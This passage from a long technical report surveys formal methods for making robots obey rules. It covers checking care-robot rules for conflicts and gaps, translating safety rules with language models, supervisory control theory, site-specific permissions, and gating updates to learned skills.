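The revised rule adds a measure, userResponsive, and applies the ban only when the person is responsive. If the person is unresponsive, the exception no longer applies and the robot must call within four minutes. The rule also shortens the ban to one minute. R2's two-minute period is longer than the ban, so if the alarm sounds at or after the fall, the robot has at least a minute in which it can lawfully call.

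This repairs both faults as Calinescu and colleagues describe them, but a narrower conflict remains. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, ninety seconds pass without a call, and then the user falls, is responsive and refuses help. R2's deadline is then thirty seconds away, but the ban on calling lasts sixty. Giving R2 priority over R3, as Calinescu and colleagues propose for the running robot, would remove this conflict too. The shorter ban also means that a conscious person's refusal binds the robot for only a minute, after which no rule stops it from calling against their wishes. The people who chose the proxy should decide whether that is acceptable, because it is a question about autonomy.

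The English rule also leaves unclear when the robot should check for assent. In the semantics of Feng and colleagues, which defines exactly what each rule means, whether an exception applies depends on the value of a measure at the moment of the trigger. When the user falls, the robot has probably not asked for assent yet, so if the user agrees thirty seconds later and the robot calls at once, it has broken the ban. Yet in the trace that Calinescu and colleagues use to illustrate a late call, the robot obtains assent just before calling. The rule therefore has two readings, which can give opposite verdicts on the same run.

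### Four kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues define the faults in terms of traces. Let R be a set of rules, and let L(R) be the set of all traces that satisfy every rule in R.

- **Conflict.** The robot can reach a situation, without having broken any rule, in which a rule applies and no continuation keeps them all. R2 and R3 conflict in this way.
- **Redundancy.** A rule is redundant if removing it from R allows no new traces. Suppose a robot must signal when a dressed user asks for open curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A further rule that it open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing. If the 20 minutes became 40, the further rule would matter again.
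- **Insufficiency.** People name a concern, meaning some behaviour they want to prevent, and L(R) still contains a trace that shows it. The original ALMI rules are insufficient against the concern that an unresponsive person lies on the floor for ten minutes without a call.
- **Over-restrictiveness.** People name a purpose and L(R) contains no trace that achieves it. If a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, it must be gone by minute 25. It can never stay with the person for half an hour.

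A redundant rule does no immediate harm, but the rules can become inconsistent if someone edits one and forgets its duplicate. Software can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone, but it can find the other two kinds of fault only if someone has written down a concern or purpose to check the rules against. It will miss a fault that matters only in a situation nobody has imagined.

Yaman and colleagues check rules in pairs, using a process algebra, a formal language for describing activities that run in parallel and react to shared events. Their tool turns each rule into a process and marks each unit of time with an event called "tock". To compare two rules, it runs their processes side by side, with shared events occurring in both at once, and searches for a state in which nothing further can happen or only time can pass. In the drone example, one rule requires the drone to go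 home within a minute when the battery is critical and the air is below 25°C. Another forbids it to go home for five minutes after its alarm sounds. The checker found a run in which the battery became critical, the alarm sounded 13 seconds later, and the two rules were deadlocked after a further 47 seconds.

Only rules that share an event can interfere in this check, which keeps each search small. The full ALMI set in Feng and colleagues' study has 39 rules, which makes at most 741 pairs. But checking pairs misses faults that appear only when three rules are considered together. In the curtains example, the 30-minute rule is redundant only because of the signalling rule and the 20-minute rule combined.

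Feng and colleagues instead run the whole set of rules through a satisfiability checker, a program that determines whether any trace could meet a list of conditions at once. To test for insufficiency, for example, they give the checker all the rules plus the concern. If it finds a trace, it displays that trace as an example of the unwanted behaviour. If it proves that none exists, the rules prevent the concern. Whenever no trace can meet the conditions, the tool uses the proof to identify the clauses that clash and highlights them in the original rules.

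The whole-set method finds conflicts in which one obligation directly blocks another but misses some less direct ones, so a clean result does not guarantee that no conflict remains. The pairwise method has the advantage that its process language can also describe the robot's design, which is how a checker found the ALMI design that finished its errand before calling for help.

### How many faults the checks find

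Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine systems, including a forest-protection drone, a factory robot, software that monitors drivers' attention, and ALMI. Teams that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and engineers wrote 233 rules, then met to review them by hand. The tool still found problems in every system, taking less than a minute for each.

The published fault totals disagree. The paper's abstract reports 62 faults, but its results table adds up to 68 that the rule-writers accepted as real and six more that they rejected as spurious. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, reports 40 faults for a set of 233 rules. The lowest count works out to just over one fault for every six rules, and the highest to one for every three or four.

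By the table's figures, 38 of the 68 problems were insufficiencies, and every system had at least one. There were also 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restrictiveness, both in the driver-attention system. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so it would arise only in rather specific circumstances, which probably explains why careful readers had missed them. Of the teams' repairs, 60% added a rule and 23% refined one.

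The people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, though they were a separate group from the tool's developers, and the study did not compare them with teams working without the tool. Some of the systems were mature and all the rules had already been reviewed manually, so the fault rate in first drafts could well be higher.

A fault report helps only if the people who wrote the rules can understand it. Early users of the tool complained that its reports listed every measure at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the list to the measures that mattered, which reduced it from 15 values to 3 in one ALMI conflict. They tested the change with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer, who all resolved faults faster with the new version. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because only four people took part and the new version also added auto-complete.

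### Translation by language models

Writing rules by hand is slow. Feng and colleagues estimate that their nine case studies took about 140 hours. A language model could propose formal rules from a safety manual in seconds, but the rules might be wrong.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this for laboratory robots in *LabGuard*. They collected 203 safety rules from manuals, chemical hazard statements and other sources, and expanded the set to 812 examples by paraphrasing them. Five annotators checked the formal version of each example. The formal version specifies, among other things, the robot actions the rule applies to, the substances it concerns, the condition to check, and whether to block the action. For example, a rule against mixing an acid with bleach applies to pouring, transferring and mixing, and its condition is that the destination container holds nothing incompatible.

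They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples, combined it with hand-written code that recognises substance names, and tested it on rules from sources it had not seen. It identified the relevant robot actions well, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of right answers a system finds with the share of its answers that are right.) However, it reproduced the exact condition in only 23.1% of cases. This figure probably understates the model's ability, since strict matching can count an equivalent condition as wrong if it is phrased differently. An authority should still read each rule before accepting it, because a rule can apply to the right action but check the wrong condition.

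Yang and colleagues then ran the translated rules as monitors in a simulated laboratory. Unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors the model produced before training to 23.8% with those it produced after training. The drop therefore measures the benefit of better translation, not of having monitors. With simple pattern-matching code instead of a language model, the rate was 34.2%.

A separate test replayed 70 unsafe scenarios. Monitors built from the trained model's translations caught 41, and those built from the human annotators' translations caught 54. The remaining 16 involved hazards, such as reactions that give off heat, for which the formal language had no suitable type of check, so even a perfect translation would have missed them. All of this took place in simulation, and Yang and colleagues say the results do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

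People have done most of the translation of traffic law by hand. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys efforts to encode traffic rules in temporal logic, including German motorway rules on following distance and overtaking, and later right-of-way rules at junctions. Researchers usually begin with a subset of the rules because encoding a whole traffic code is laborious.

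Some of the recent work Manas and colleagues cover uses language models differently. In one system, software retrieves the laws that apply to the current scene, and a language model interprets them as advice for the car's planner, such as to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. This approach adapts easily to local law and produces an explanation in plain language, but it leaves an authority with no fixed formal rule to inspect before the car drives. Manas and colleagues describe it as experimental.

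A safer use of a language model may be to explain faults to the people who wrote the rules. Calinescu and colleagues mention a tool that does this for conflicts that the process-algebra checker finds. A poor explanation does not remove the conflict, and the checker will report it again.

### Can an authority check the formal version?

An authority that accepts a formal rule in place of its own text needs someone who can tell whether the two match. Researchers often assume that formal rules are easy to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed this about temporal logic and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

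They ran such a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid and a set of constraints in signal temporal logic. Participants had to decide whether the constraints were valid, meaning that every plan satisfying them would win the game, whether some plan could satisfy them and still lose, or whether no plan could satisfy them. After instruction and practice questions, each person judged 30 cases. The constraints appeared as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees.

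The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the constraints were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve constraints. They judged valid ones correctly more than half the time, but they also misjudged constraints that allowed a losing plan more than half the time. For a regulator, wrongly approving a rule is worse than wrongly rejecting one, since the approved rule could permit an accident.

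People who knew formal methods scored higher on average, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with these methods were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Although participants preferred the English version, the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about SLEEC rules, which rely on resembling English, though the experiment did not test them.

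The task was harder than some real reviews because the game was new to everyone and participants had to consider every possible plan without software to help. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people trained in temporal logic judged whether one trace satisfied one formula. Those people had only two answers to choose from and scored much better, but in parts of the data they too had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

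People are therefore better at judging a particular run than at judging a formula, and several tools make use of this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving scenarios from an international standard into signal temporal logic, describes a debugger that generates examples of what a formula means. The person writing the formula compares the examples with what they intended and revises the formula. The researchers found that they needed the debugger themselves, despite their backgrounds in logic.

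*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and does not require the user to write a formula. The software starts with up to millions of candidate formulas and shows the user example runs. The user labels each run acceptable or unacceptable, and the software discards the candidates that are inconsistent with that label. An official who knows what a robot should do but cannot write logic could do this labelling. However, the method depends on correct labels, and borderline runs are hard to label correctly when the requirement is vague.

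Another approach is to teach more people to read the logic. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game for this purpose, but its designers have not yet studied how much players learn.

The most useful examples to show an authority are runs in which the robot behaves badly. Siu and colleagues suspect that their participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who sees only sensible runs could make the same mistake. Feng and colleagues' insufficiency check produces runs in which the robot follows every rule but still does something unwanted. Asking an official whether they would accept such a run seems a better use of their time than asking them to approve a page of formulas.

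### Vague words and exceptions

The main objection to formal rules is that much of the law is vague for good reason. A requirement to keep a "sufficient" distance lets a court consider the weather, the road and the state of the brakes. Once an engineer replaces "sufficient" with a number, the car follows the engineer's rule, which will sometimes be stricter and sometimes looser than the law.

One reply is to report margins. Manas and colleagues point out that signal temporal logic can express how far a car was from breaking a distance rule, so an assessor can tell a near miss from comfortable compliance. But somebody still has to choose the point from which to measure the margin.

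It is better to decide what a vague word means openly and with lawyers present. Manas and colleagues describe a method for rewriting a traffic law in structured English, then in Boolean logic, and drawing the result as a diagram that legal experts can check. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shared collections of requirements for each type of application, so that manufacturers of care robots don't each have to define dignity for themselves. These measures record who decided what a vague word would mean for a given machine and allow an authority to object, although the law itself remains imprecise.

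Formal rules work less well when stakeholders disagree about the value a vague word refers to. Calinescu and colleagues accept that people may interpret the same principle differently and never agree. In that case, a formal rule hides a dispute that the vague wording had left open.

Exceptions raise a related problem because no list of them is ever complete. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. In the study by Feng and colleagues, a robot that helps people dress had 31 rules and 39 exceptions. Each new exception can conflict with an existing rule, as the ALMI assent clause did, so the team has to run the checks again after every repair. The team also has to decide when to stop, and Calinescu and colleagues say methods for deciding this still need to be developed.

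Ranking the rules reduces the number of exceptions needed. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", in which a planner may break a lower-ranked rule if that is the only way to follow a higher-ranked one. A car can cross a solid line to avoid hitting an obstacle, without a separate exception for every kind of obstacle. For ALMI, ranking the smoke-alarm rule above the assent rule would resolve any conflict between them, and the ban could stay at four minutes.

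A ranking needs its own justification, and many authorities have never said which of their rules matters more. A robot conforms to an unranked set of rules if it breaks none of them, but under a ranked set it can break a rule and still conform if that was the only way to keep a more important one. Checking this requires information about what else the robot could have done at the time.

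## Building the library of permitted behaviours

A library of permitted behaviours lets anyone reading a trace look up what else the robot could have done. Engineers can write the library by hand, or software can compute it from a model of the robot and the formal rules. If the model is correct, a computed library guarantees that no event outside the robot's control can make the robot break a rule. A handwritten library is easier to start and can include skills that no simple model captures, but the engineers have to anticipate every difficult case themselves.

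### Computing a library from the rules

Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham set out the main method, supervisory control theory, in 1987. Lopes, Trenkwalder and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control theory applied to swarm robotics*, explain it for roboticists. The theory treats the robot and its surroundings as a generator of event sequences. The generator has a finite number of states, and events such as "start cleaning" or "person arrives" move it from one state to another. Formally, it is

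G = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, Qₘ),

where Q is the set of states, Σ the set of events and q₀ the starting state. The function δ gives the next state for each event that can happen in a state, and is undefined for events that cannot. Qₘ contains the marked states, which usually represent a finished task. L(G) is the set of all event sequences that the generator can produce.

The rules define the set of permitted sequences, K, which is a subset of L(G). A supervisor enforces the rules by blocking events that would lead outside K, but it can't block some events, such as a person walking in. The theory therefore divides events into controllable ones, Σc, which the supervisor can block, and uncontrollable ones, Σu, which it cannot. Commands to motors and locks are usually controllable, while sensor readings and people's actions are not.

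A supervisor can enforce K only if no uncontrollable event can take the robot outside it. Let K̄ contain every sequence in K and every opening part of one. K is controllable if

∀s ∈ K̄, ∀e ∈ Σu: se ∈ L(G) ⇒ se ∈ K̄,

where se is the sequence s followed by the event e. In words, if the robot has kept the rules so far and something it can't prevent happens next, the rules must allow the result.

Rules that people write often fail this condition, and the supervisor then has to enforce a smaller set. Fortunately there is always a largest one. Take any two controllable subsets of K and combine them. Every opening sequence s in the combined set comes from one of the two, and if an uncontrollable event e can follow s, that subset already contains se. The combined set is therefore controllable too. The same argument works for all the controllable subsets of K at once, and their union is the largest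 permitted set that any supervisor can enforce. (It may be empty, in which case no supervisor can enforce the rules on this robot.)

To find this set, software starts with every state the rules allow and deletes the bad ones, where an uncontrollable event that the rules forbid could happen. It also deletes any state from which uncontrollable events alone could lead to a bad one. Finally, it deletes states with no remaining path to a marked state, so that the robot can always finish. These deletions can create new bad states, so the software repeats the process until nothing changes.

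### A cleaning robot and an unlocked door

Suppose a robot must never clean while a person is in the room. It can lock the door only when the room is empty, and people can arrive only when the room is empty and unlocked. The door is locked or unlocked, the room is occupied or empty, and the robot is cleaning or not. Of the eight combinations, the two with a person behind a locked door never occur, which leaves six states. The robot controls four events (starting and stopping cleaning, and locking and unlocking the door) but does not control arrivals and departures.

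| State | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, empty, idle | Kept | An arrival breaks no rule |
| Unlocked, empty, cleaning | Removed | A person could arrive at any moment |
| Unlocked, occupied, idle | Kept | The robot is not cleaning |
| Unlocked, occupied, cleaning | Removed | The rule forbids it |
| Locked, empty, idle | Kept | Nobody can arrive |
| Locked, empty, cleaning | Kept | Nobody can arrive |

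The rule forbids only one of the six states, but the formula shows why a second must also be forbidden. Starting from an unlocked, empty room, let s be "start cleaning", which breaks no rule, and let e be "person arrives", which the robot can't prevent. The sequence se is possible but not permitted, so the rule as written is not controllable. Stopping very quickly doesn't solve this, because the robot is already cleaning when the person enters the room.

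The supervisor keeps the robot within the four remaining states by preventing it from starting to clean while the door is unlocked and from unlocking the door while cleaning. The calculation derived the requirement to lock the door before cleaning from the rule about people and the model of the door, without anyone having written it as a rule.

The result depends heavily on which events the robot controls. If the hospital gives its nurses a key, unlocking becomes uncontrollable. The software must then also delete "locked, empty, cleaning", because a nurse could turn it into "unlocked, empty, cleaning". The three states that remain are all idle. If the designers had marked cleaning as a state that must stay reachable, the software would delete everything, and they would learn before buying the robot that it could never lawfully clean. One remedy is a lock that stops the brushes before the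 bolt moves, which makes unlocking during cleaning physically impossible.

The supervisor can block events but cannot cause them, so an authority that wants clean rooms has to add a rule that requires cleaning.

### Restricting the robot no more than necessary

The largest enforceable set matters to manufacturers as well as authorities, because it leaves the robot's own planner as much choice as the rules safely allow. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) extends the idea to software agents whose situations are too varied to list in a finite table of states. The paper describes these situations in logic and defines each action by the conditions it requires and the facts it changes.

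In the example, an express shipment must travel from a warehouse to a café, be unloaded and be signed for without ever being delayed. One road leads to a junction where bad weather or roadworks can hold the vehicle up, and the agent cannot prevent either. The supervisor therefore bars that road, even though a delivery along it might well arrive without a delay. The supervisor leaves two other roads open for the last part of the journey, one usable only at night, and the agent may choose between them on cost or any other grounds.

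Computing a supervisor at the level of individual roads becomes unwieldy as the map grows. Banihashemi and colleagues group small actions into larger ones, such as "take route B", each carried out by a short program. They prove that designers can compute the supervisor for the large actions first, then work out the details of each action separately, and get a result as permissive as computing everything at once. The proof requires that a large action count as controllable only when its detailed version is. For a care robot, an authority could review "deliver a meal" without reviewing every turn in the corridor, but only if the short description showed every event that the robot could not block.

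In this richer setting, the set of permitted behaviours can be infinite. Banihashemi and colleagues describe their basic definition as more of a specification than a conventional program, and they point to an alternative construction that checks possible continuations as the agent runs.

### Six hundred robots

Lopes and colleagues used supervisory control theory to program swarms, large groups of small robots that each run the same software and sense only their immediate surroundings. For each task, they wrote generators to model what a robot could do and other generators to express the rules. A tool called Nadzoru then computed the supervisors and produced the code.

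The code runs in a loop. If an uncontrollable event has occurred, such as a message from another robot, it updates its current state. Otherwise it lists the controllable events that every relevant supervisor permits, picks one, and calls the function that carries it out. Programmers still write those functions by hand. The supervisor's guarantee about events still holds even if the function for "turn clockwise" turns the robot the other way.

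The number of states is the main practical difficulty. If the cleaning robot has ten rooms, each room can be unlocked and empty, unlocked and occupied, or locked and empty, and the robot can be idle or cleaning in one of the ten, which makes 3¹⁰ × 11, or 649,539 states. But the rule for each room concerns only that room's door, its occupants and whether the robot is cleaning there, so ten supervisors with four states each can enforce the same rules.

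Lopes and colleagues compared ways of dividing the work on four tasks. The table gives the total number of states in the finished supervisors.

| Task | One supervisor for all rules | One per rule, each with the whole robot model | One per rule, each with only the relevant parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers separate around coloured leaders | 128 | 256 | 32 |
| Robots gather together | 7 | 8 | 8 |
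| Robots push objects into a cluster | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Leaders collect balanced teams | 130 | 488 | 79 |

Using only the relevant parts was the most compact method for the larger tasks. The supervisors used less than two kilobytes of memory in every case, so even very cheap robots could store them. But separate supervisors can conflict, with each permitting a next action that another blocks, so designers have to check for this as they do for conflicts between the written rules.

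The team ran 50 trials with physical robots. In ten of them, 600 Kilobot robots formed teams around leaders, and each leader had to accept nearly equal numbers of two types of follower. In another ten, 40 larger e-puck robots had to gather. One to three robots stopped responding in five of those trials, but the rest gathered every time. Five e-pucks also clustered 20 objects about as well as they had with an earlier controller that did not use the theory. The same supervisors worked on both kinds of robot for the separation task.

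These trials are good evidence that software can turn rules into code that works on real robots, but much weaker evidence that the robots never broke a rule. The researchers judged the team-forming trials by eye and acknowledge that monitoring 600 robots continuously is difficult, so they could have missed an occasional forbidden move. The rules also described group tasks in an arena and did not protect anyone.

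### The same rules at different sites

An authority usually writes for many sites, so its rules refer to "the visitor" or "the entrance" rather than a particular person or door. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) separates these general rules from the local facts. It defines an institution as a set of roles, actions, artefacts (relevant objects) and norms that connect them. For example, a trading institution has a buyer and a seller, and its norms include "the buyer must pay" and "the buyer pays before receiving the goods".

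A grounding connects the institution to a site by assigning roles to particular people or robots, actions to things they can physically do, and artefacts to real objects. In Tomic and colleagues' grounding, the buyer is a small humanoid robot called Nao, the seller is a person called Sally, paying is handing something over, and the goods are a battery.

The grounding must first be admissible, which means that every agent in a role can perform the actions the role requires with at least one suitable object, and that each role has an allowed number of agents. This check catches rules that demand a behaviour missing from the library, such as a rule that requires a robot without an arm to open doors.

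Each norm then corresponds to a set of acceptable traces. Let τ be a trace over a time interval I, giving the state of the site at every moment, and let ⟦n⟧ be the set of traces that satisfy norm n at this site. The trace adheres to the institution if

(I, τ) ∈ ⟦n⟧ for every norm n.

A single trace, planned or observed, conforms if it adheres to the norms. If Nao hands over cash and Sally hands back a battery, the trace conforms. If Sally hands back the cash instead, the trace fails because Nao has not received the goods, even though Nao paid and then received something. Software can check a trace by treating it and the norms as a list of constraints and testing whether they can all be satisfied at once.

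Tomic and colleagues tested the framework in a laboratory with a chasing game, in which a runner visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each while a catcher follows. A planner generated a trace that satisfied the norms, and two robots carried it out. The researchers then gave the runner's role to a child by changing one entry in the grounding, which shows that the same norms can serve different participants. However, a single game is not enough to establish how well the method would work in a busy ward.

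A good rule can also fail because of how a site grounds it. In a hospital, someone has to decide whether "the room" includes the adjoining bathroom. If the grounding leaves the bathroom out, a trace in which the robot cleans while a patient is in the shower adheres to every norm. An authority therefore needs to inspect the grounding at each site as well as the general rules. It would also have to combine institutions, since a ward's own rules apply alongside the hospital's fire rules. Tomic and colleagues left combining institutions to later work.

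### Libraries that engineers write by hand

Many programmers use behaviour trees to organise what a robot does. Each branch ends in an action or a condition, and software runs through the tree many times a second. Each node returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

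A designer might give the cleaning robot the sequence "room empty?" and then "clean", with "wait" as the fallback. This tree is easy to read, but it lets the robot clean an empty room with the door unlocked, a state that the calculation removed. If someone walks in, the robot breaks the rule by cleaning briefly with a person in the room, until the software rechecks the condition and stops it. The designer can fix this by adding the condition "door locked?" and making sure that no other branch unlocks the door during cleaning, but has to notice the fault first. A monitor attached to the tree would report the fault only after somebody had walked in.

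The actions in such a tree are often skills, reusable programs for tasks such as grasping a cup. A skill's entry in the library needs conditions for starting and stopping. In the shipment example, the agent may take a road only if it is at one end of that road. Research on learned skills uses a similar structure called an option, which consists of the states where the skill may start, the policy that chooses its movements, and a rule for when it ends.

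Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, show what can happen without a proper stopping condition. In simulation, four learned modules controlled a two-armed robot that had to put a peg into a hole. The robot switched modules on a fixed timetable, whether or not the current one had finished. Of the runs in which the robot reached the correct position, it was still there at the end in only 2.3%. With a single module given the same total training, the figure was 73.4%. When the researchers replaced the timetable with a stopping condition, the robot held its position more often in every repeat of the experiment.

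They also compared their system's documentation with its code, which is unusually useful for anyone who has to approve a library.

| Feature | What the documentation or design described | What the code did |
|---|---|---|
| Skill modules | One for each phase of the task | Four modules trained on the whole task, with different labels |
| Choosing a module | A planner selects the next one | A fixed timetable selected it |
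| Ways of learning | Trial and error, imitation, and code from a language model | Only trial and error ran |
| Failed skills | Time limits and a switch to another skill | Neither existed |
| Force limit | A cap on contact force in newtons | A second speed limit, with no force measurement |
| Version control | A gate and rollback in the robot's runtime software | Both ran in a separate experiment program |

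If an authority had approved this library based on its documents, it would have approved skills and a force limit that did not exist. The developers found this only by reading and running the code, so an assessor should ask for evidence that each listed safeguard has operated at least once.

### Permission for one robot at one site

A product's library does not specify whether a particular robot may use a particular skill in a particular building. *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance; Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a system of permissions for deciding this. The system combines a safety test of the robot's AI model, an independent assessment of the complete robot, and a local authorisation, which the site operator grants together with a named responsible person.

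Each authorisation covers one identified robot, one type of task and one site. The same machine could therefore work alone in a warehouse but need supervision in a care home. Eide and Holt illustrate the difference between ability and permission with the example of a resident who asks a robot for insulin. Even if the robot can fetch the insulin and hand it over, it should refuse, alert the nursing staff and record the request.

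Autonomy levels run from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, where the robot operates without restriction. The scheme has no way to approve A5. The type of contact and the way the robot learns both limit the level that can be granted.

| Circumstance | Highest permitted autonomy |
|---|---|
| Physical assistance to a person | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical actions on the body | A1, with clinicians responsible |
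| Software that is frozen or changes only through approved updates | A4 |
| Learning at the site | A3 |
| Learning shared across a fleet | A2, unless each site approves the changes |

In one worked example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts at A2, supervised task by task. To reach A3, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at that site, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of its fallback procedure in at least 98% of cases, and no unresolved injury or near miss. Any harm to a vulnerable person would automatically revoke the grant.

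The intervention limit works out at one intervention in 400 hours, and 400 hours is too short to establish the rate. If interventions happen independently, a robot that needed none in that time could still have a true rate of about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their thresholds are proposals and are not based on evidence.

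ARC's entire authorisation scheme is a design, and no robot has operated under a grant. The care-home case and its scores are illustrations. Wybe Labs employees wrote the scheme, and their company also wrote the independent assessment and local authorisation parts. They invited comments on the local authorisation part until the end of November 2026.

Software that enforces site-specific permissions has been tested in simulation. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a layer between a robot's planner and its skills. The layer checks each requested skill against a policy for the current environment, so an action it allows in simulation may need human approval near people. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. About one in 26 got through, a high rate for a check that every request has to pass.

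### When a skill changes

A robot can stop conforming to the rules after an update even if the rules haven't changed. Ordinary software has version numbers and release tests, and it can be rolled back to the previous version. A retrained skill is harder to manage because nobody can tell what changed by reading the old and new neural networks.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose that every new version of a skill go through four checks before it can control the robot:

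- whether the rest of the software can still call it
- whether the current policies still cover everything it may do
- whether it behaves acceptably when it runs
- whether the robot can still recover if it fails

After tests in a sandbox (an isolated simulation), the new version runs in "shadow", receiving the same inputs as the current version, which alone controls the robot. If the new version passes, the software activates and monitors it, and restores the old version if performance deteriorates.

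The researchers who built this process tested it on simulated tasks of grasping, aligning and placing objects. The initial checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty updates they had created and accepted all 18 good ones. Many of the faults were easy to detect because the new version declared a different interface or broader permissions. Later stages are meant to catch the rest, and 40% of the regressions appeared only in the shadow stage. When the researchers disturbed an activated skill, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases.

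Over six rounds of updates, the process let no unsafe version into service. Without it, 60% of the experiment's repeats had an unsafe activation in the final round. But the process also lost much of the improvement in task success that updating brought. Robots that never updated succeeded in 65.5% of tasks, those that took every update in 72.9%, and those that used the checks in 67.4%. On these averages, the checked robots kept about a quarter of the improvement, but the results varied enough that the true share is uncertain.

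*Evolving Skill Modules* tested a simpler gate on the peg-in-hole task. Qin and colleagues ran the old and new versions 30 times each and accepted the new one only if its average score was no more than 10% lower. The gate rejected all 12 new versions that they had deliberately damaged, but this was nearly inevitable because they had chosen the amount of damage to exceed the threshold. It is more informative that the gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, with the rate ranging from zero to 50% between repeats.

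The rollback software activated every version and restored the old one if the score fell more than 15% below its recent level. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions, and all three misses came in the same repeat. The software could detect a drop only after a damaged version had controlled the robot, which could be too late for a skill that involves lifting a person.

Both the gate and the rollback compare a version with recent ones, so small losses can accumulate. If five successive versions each scored 9% lower than the one before, the gate could accept all of them, and the last would score nearly 40% lower than the original. An authority could prevent this by requiring a comparison with the version it originally approved.

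### Permitted lists against prohibitions

An authority can restrict a robot with a closed list of permitted actions or with prohibitions that leave everything else permitted. The two are equivalent when the model is complete. For example, the cleaning robot's supervisor can be written as the moves allowed in four states or as a ban on two kinds of move, and the robot behaves identically. They differ when the model is incomplete. If an update gives the robot a steam jet that nobody has assessed, the closed list blocks its use, but the two prohibitions allow it.

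A list of permitted behaviours makes a robot more predictable than a list of prohibitions does, because an inspector knows in advance every kind of action the robot could take. The list does not always show which action will come next, since robots in the team-forming swarm could pick one at random when several were allowed. That swarm also needed supervisors with 79 states and 452 transitions between them, and supporters of prohibitions can argue that lists this long are unreadable in practice. But an inspector can review the model and the rules and let software check the rest, instead of reading the supervisor line by line.

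Unforeseen situations are harder to cover with a list. Suppose the cleaning robot finds someone unconscious in the corridor and its list contains no way to call for help. A robot with only prohibitions could call for help by any means it had. Supporters of lists respond that an authority can't assess improvisation, and that the list can include a general fallback. In ARC's version, the robot secures anything it is holding, announces what is happening, moves to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. This works in many unforeseen situations if waiting is safe and the person answers.

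Closed lists also grow quickly, as the ten-room calculation shows. Splitting the supervisor by rule helps when the rules concern separate things, but it helps less when they all involve the same arm or corridor. A list of prohibitions starts out shorter, but this advantage shrinks as the list gains exceptions.

Learned skills weaken both approaches. A list may contain "grasp the cup", but the neural network behind that name can produce movements nobody has seen, and retraining can change them without changing the name. Prohibitions on speed, force or position seem better suited to learned skills because they apply to every version, but they can also fail badly. In the *Evolving Skill Modules* study, Qin and colleagues' safety layer removed at least 98% of violations on five of six simulated tasks, mostly by cancelling the robot's entire command. With its safety margin, the forbidden zone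 covered a 26-centimetre square in the middle of the workspace, and the layer cancelled between 75% and 100% of commands. On the sixth task, it removed only 35% of violations because it monitored just one of the robot's two arms.

The robot completed no tasks with the layer switched on. It had completed only one run in 300 without the layer, so the cancelled commands are better evidence that the layer stopped the robot from working. The layer would have scored excellently on a count of violations. Anyone testing prohibitions should also measure whether the robot can still do its job, ideally by first checking that the limits allow a movement already known to be safe.

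A robot can also learn the rules during training. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, classify each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral as a trace unfolds, and turn the result into rewards and penalties for a learning robot. A norm such as "pay before taking the goods" is neutral while the robot has done neither. This training can make a learned skill more likely to follow the rules, but penalties only discourage violations, whereas a supervisor blocks them.

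A closed list suits decisions that people can name and review, such as which version of a skill a robot may use in a given ward, while prohibitions suit quantities that sensors can measure whichever skill the robot is using, such as speed near a person. A hospital could approve version 3 of "deliver a meal" for one corridor and cap the robot's speed there, and neither restriction would depend on the other being complete.

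## Proving that a robot's design obeys the rules

If software computes a supervisor from the rules, the supervisor will obey them if its model is correct. But engineers write most robot software by hand, so they need another way to show that the finished design obeys the rules. They can use model checking or theorem proving. In theorem proving, a person constructs a mathematical argument and a program checks each step.

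### What each method needs

A model checker needs a model of the system and a requirement in temporal logic. The model specifies variables, their starting values and how they can change. The checker begins at the starting state, follows every possible change and records the states it reaches. When it finds no new states, it has covered every run of the model, including infinitely long ones. If it finds a violation, it produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that violates the requirement. For a liveness rule such as "the robot eventually returns to its charger", the counterexample ends in a loop that the robot could repeat forever without docking.

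The number of states grows so quickly, as it did for the ten-room cleaning robot, that engineers leave details out of the model. The proof can't cover anything they leave out. A variant called program model checking searches the robot's actual code. Fisher and colleagues explain that this makes it easier to show that the model matches the program, but can make the search slow.

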